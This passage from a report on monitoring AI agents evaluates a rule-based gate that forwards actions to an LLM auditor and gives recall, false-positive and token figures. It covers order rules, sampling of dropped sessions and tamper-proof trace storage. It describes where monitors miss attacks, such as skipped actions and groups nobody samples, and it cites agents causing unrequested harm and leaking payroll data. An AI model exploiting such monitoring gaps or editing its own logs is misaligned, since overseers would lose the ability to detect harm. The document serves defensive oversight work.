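Nobody wrote the final rules by hand. The gate started with a single rule that forwarded every action that could change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues accepted a revision only if it raised

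J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × C/C₀

where C is the number of tokens used per run and C₀ is the number used by the starting version.

They tested the system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents may do harm. The test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, all on tasks absent from the tuning data.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
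|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and recall by about nine percentage points. The auditor caught ten unsafe runs only when it checked every action. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could determine what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor checked the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

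These results don't show how much the sequence rules added, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the gate without them. Tuning also changed the auditor's instructions, which probably mattered a lot. The untuned version audited almost three times as many actions as the tuned one but caught only half as many unsafe runs.

The recall figures also depend on refusals. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused an audit request, usually because the trace contained harmful material, and the system treated each refusal as an alarm. Of the tuned version's 59 detections, 14 came only from refusals. Without them, recall would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for auditing every action.

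The false-positive rate is uncertain too. It was 5.9% on the test set but 24.2% on a validation set with 33 safe runs. If 2% of runs were unsafe, precision would be about 20% with the test set's rates and 6% with the validation set's.

In two further simulations, both the gated version and full auditing caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs. The gate saved 82% of the tokens in one simulation and 86% in the other, mostly because it forwarded almost nothing from the harmless runs. It would probably save less with an agent that regularly handles sensitive data.

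Filtering actions is less risky than filtering whole sessions. If the gate skips a payroll read, the read stays in the trace, and the auditor may still receive it later when the agent tries to send an email. If a filter drops the whole session, the LLM monitor has no later chance to see the read.

### Adding order rules

An operator can add a few order rules to a counting filter and forward a session if either its counts or its sequence looks suspicious. In the example with 1,000 office sessions, a rule that flags outside email sent after a payroll read forwards exactly the 20 leaks, whereas the rule that ignores order forwards 52 sessions. Sessions average 23,000 tokens, so the LLM monitor reads about 736,000 fewer tokens with the order rule.

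The saving would be much larger for an assistant in a payroll department, where most sessions might include both a payroll read and an outside email. Most of the work the rule requires is writing it and keeping its list of tools up to date.

Pogorelec reports that Google plans to let customers write detectors in plain language, combine them with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. An operator could use such a test to see how many additional sessions a new rule would forward before putting it into use.

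### Sampling sessions that the filter dropped

Order rules cover only harms that someone has anticipated. To find others, the operator can send a random sample of the dropped sessions to the LLM monitor or to a person. Otherwise the operator learns only about the sessions that the filter forwards. Anthropic, for example, compared harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

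In the example with 10,000 sessions, the filter drops 7,964, of which 46 contain an attack. A random sample of 500 of the dropped sessions would contain about three attacks. If the monitors' errors are independent, the LLM monitor would catch two or three of them and raise about 110 false alarms. Sampling is therefore an inefficient way to catch individual attacks and is mainly useful for estimating how many the filter misses.

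Even a clean sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes finds no attack in n randomly chosen sessions, we can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the dropped sessions are attacks. For 500 sessions the limit is 0.6%, or 48 of the 7,964 dropped sessions. To lower the limit to 10 attacks, the reviewer would have to read about 2,400 sessions. At 90 seconds each, the pace Dang assumed for approving new sequences, that would take 60 hours.

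The operator can get more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily, such as sessions that combine sensitive data with outside messages. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the operator must then weight each sampled session by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every group should keep some chance of selection, or an attacker could hide in one that nobody reads.

A sample of the sessions that the LLM monitor cleared is also worth reviewing. In the example, the monitor clears 1,489 forwarded sessions, and 24 of them (1.6%) contain an attack. That is almost three times the rate among the sessions that the filter dropped.

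### Keeping the raw traces

An operator who keeps the full traces as well as the counts can apply a new rule to old sessions, find out whom an attack affected and measure what the filter missed. Storing 10,000 sessions takes about one gigabyte at roughly 100 kilobytes per session, the size in the data that Richards and colleagues released.

Loss of privacy is the larger drawback. Google Cloud requires customers to record the agent's prompts and responses before its system can analyze them. An operator who can't keep such text for long could delete it after a few weeks and keep only the ordered tool names and times, which are enough to apply simple rules about the order of actions.

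The agent must not be able to change its own log. Zhang and colleagues keep traces in a separate environment where the agent can add events but can't read, edit or delete earlier ones. A later review can then show which salaries the agent sent and to whom.
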